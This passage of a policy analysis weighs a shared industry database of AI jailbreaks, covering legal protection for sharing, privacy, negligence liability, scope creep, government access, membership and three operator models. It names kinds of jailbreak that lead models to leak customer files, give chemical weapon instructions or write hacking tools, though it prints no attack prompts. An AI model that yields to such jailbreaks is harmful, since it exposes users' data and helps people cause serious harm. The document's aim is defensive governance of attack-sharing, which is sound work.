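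The act may not cover most jailbreaks even if Congress renews it. Legis1, a political news service, notes that the act does not specifically address AI. The act defines a cybersecurity threat in terms of harm to an information system or the data in it, and excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. A jailbreak that makes Birch's assistant leak a customer's files would probably qualify. One that gets instructions for a chemical weapon doesn't harm any computer, so a court might treat it as only a breach of Birch's terms. A jailbreak that gets a model to write hacking tools falls between these cases, because the tools threaten other people's computers but don't harm Birch's.

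The act is therefore least likely to protect the sharing of weapons jailbreaks, which are among those that worry developers most. The FMF's agreement can define members' obligations to one another, but it cannot stop an outsider from suing them. Congress could remove the doubt by adding attacks on AI safeguards to the definition.

### Privacy law

People put names, medical details and business secrets into prompts, so a captured jailbreak may contain personal data about its writer or someone else. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Privacy Notice*, what its members share is mostly technical but can include online identifiers and information about users' prompts and the model's answers.

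In Europe the FMF may rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that lets an organisation use personal data without consent if its reasons outweigh the person's rights. That argument is strong for a weapons jailbreak but much weaker for a rude poem. It is also stronger if Alder shares only the reusable wrapper, because cutting the rest of the prompt would remove much of the personal data. CISA 2015 similarly requires companies to remove personally identifiable information, according to Legis1.

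Europeans can ask the FMF for access to their data, ask for its erasure, or object to its use. But few people will know that a member has shared their prompt. The FMF may also turn down a request if it cannot confirm that the data belong to the person asking. If Alder removes a user's name to protect them, the FMF may be unable to find that user's prompt in the pool. Storage limits would help people who never learn that they are in the database. In its Lantern review, BSR recommended time limits for keeping personal data and technical barriers to downloading signals in bulk.

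### Liability for a known flaw

A shared entry can also become evidence of negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that developers may avoid documenting risks for this reason. Suppose Alder's entry reaches Birch on 1 March, Birch does nothing, and somebody uses the jailbreak to cause harm in April. A victim's lawyer could use the entry to show that Birch had known about the jailbreak for a month.

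If Birch declines to receive entries because that seems safer, it may not be protected for long, since a victim could argue that a careful developer would have joined the pool. Under CISA 2015, receiving a threat indicator creates no duty to act on it, but this helps Birch only if the jailbreak counts as an indicator.

Some proposals would protect developers much more broadly. In April 2026 OpenAI testified for SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm traceable to the most advanced AI models. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", and OpenAI later withdrew its support. A narrower law could protect a company that tests each serious entry within a few days and records what it did. This would reduce the incentive to ignore warnings, and a company that ignored them would still be liable.

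### Scope creep and government access

In 2016 social media executives were reluctant to build a terrorism database. One predicted that governments "would all come knocking". The companies had announced a database by the end of that year, after attacks in Paris and Brussels and threats of European legislation. Politicians and researchers have since proposed similar arrangements, often modelled on the child abuse lists, for foreign influence campaigns, deepfakes and hate speech.

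An AI pool could expand in the same way, from weapons to election falsehoods, sexual fiction or advice for protesters. A list of prompts would affect what people can ask in private, whereas GIFCT's hashes mostly affect what people post. Commercial interests could widen the scope too. The FMF limits its agreement to risks to national security and public safety, yet OpenAI has already used it to share information about rivals copying its models.

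The pool could keep a separate list for each kind of harm, so a member could use the weapons list without accepting the others. Adding a new list could require public notice and the consent of outside experts. It would also help to follow Douek's rule that where material is legal and people disagree about it, each company should make its own rule and defend it openly. The pool could then share jailbreaks that give serious help with a biological weapon, while each developer decided for itself about sexual fiction.

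Governments may want to read a jailbreak database as well as add to it. Full examples would give an intelligence agency tested ways to misuse foreign and domestic models. The FMF's privacy notice allows it to give personal data to authorities in response to valid legal demands. According to BSR, Lantern participants must disclose any government request, influence or attempt at access within 14 days. An AI pool could adopt the same rule and publish yearly totals, although a court order might sometimes prevent disclosure.

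### Small, open-weight and Chinese developers

GIFCT expects members to publish their policies, regular transparency reports and a commitment to human rights. These conditions could shut out small companies, so GIFCT helps applicants meet them. With that help, three companies published their first transparency reports in 2025. An AI pool could offer similar help and charge fees based on each member's size. It would also need to give small members votes, because otherwise the largest developers would decide what every member's assistants refuse.

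An open-weight developer could use the pool mainly to train the next version of its model. Companies that host open-weight models for paying customers can check the prompts they receive, so they should be allowed to join the pool too, even if they have never trained a model.

The hardest membership question is whether to admit Chinese developers. Excluding a company such as DeepSeek, whose model was easy to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, would leave attackers an obvious alternative to members' models. But American members may fear that a Chinese company would have to hand working jailbreaks to its government, and Chinese companies could fear the same of American members.

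Allison-Hope and colleagues faced a similar problem at GIFCT. They recommended recruiting more companies outside the United States, with different classes of membership, attention to local laws and the power to expel members. They also warned against assuming that foreign companies are always riskier. An AI pool could start by giving Chinese developers keyed hashes and alerts about common weaknesses, but not full examples. The hashes and alerts would stop some copied attacks.

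### Three possible operators

An industry body such as the FMF could run the database, or developers could pay for the independent clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose. The government could also run the database, perhaps through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where CNAS wants officials to test jailbreaks.

| Question | Industry body | Independent clearinghouse | Government centre |
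|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what belongs on the list? | Member companies | Its staff, under published rules | Officials |
| Who can audit it? | People the members admit | Outside experts, if its charter requires this | Official inspectors, though some records may be secret |
| Who hears a second appeal from a blocked user? | Probably nobody | The clearinghouse | An agency or a court |
| How great is the antitrust risk? | Highest, because competitors set the rules | Lower, if members do not control it | Lowest, if a law sets the terms |
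| How easily could officials widen the scope? | By pressing companies | By pressing its staff or funders | Directly, within the law |
| Could Chinese developers take part? | If members agree | Most easily, with limited access | Least easily |
| How soon could it start? | Soonest | After finding staff and money | Soon for testing, later for a live feed |

The FMF's members already exchange jailbreaks, so it could start a narrow list covering weapons and cyberattacks now. It is poorly suited to handling appeals permanently, because the companies that added the entries would also judge complaints about them.

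A government centre could require companies to take part and could test jailbreaks on everyone's models. But constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and not to ordinary private companies, so a centre that examined users' prompts could face legal challenges that Birch would not. In 2016 a US federal court ruled that NCMEC, although private, counted as a government entity because it performed essential government functions. Users might also trust a government centre less with their private questions.

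The clearinghouse is the best of the three for handling appeals and audits, provided that its members cannot threaten its budget when they dislike a decision. Developers could reduce that risk by committing their fees several years in advance. GIFCT spent about $3.2 million in 2025, and a jailbreak pool would probably cost more, since it would need secure computers and staff who can reproduce attacks. Governments could recommend entries and receive urgent warnings, but the clearinghouse's staff would decide what to list.
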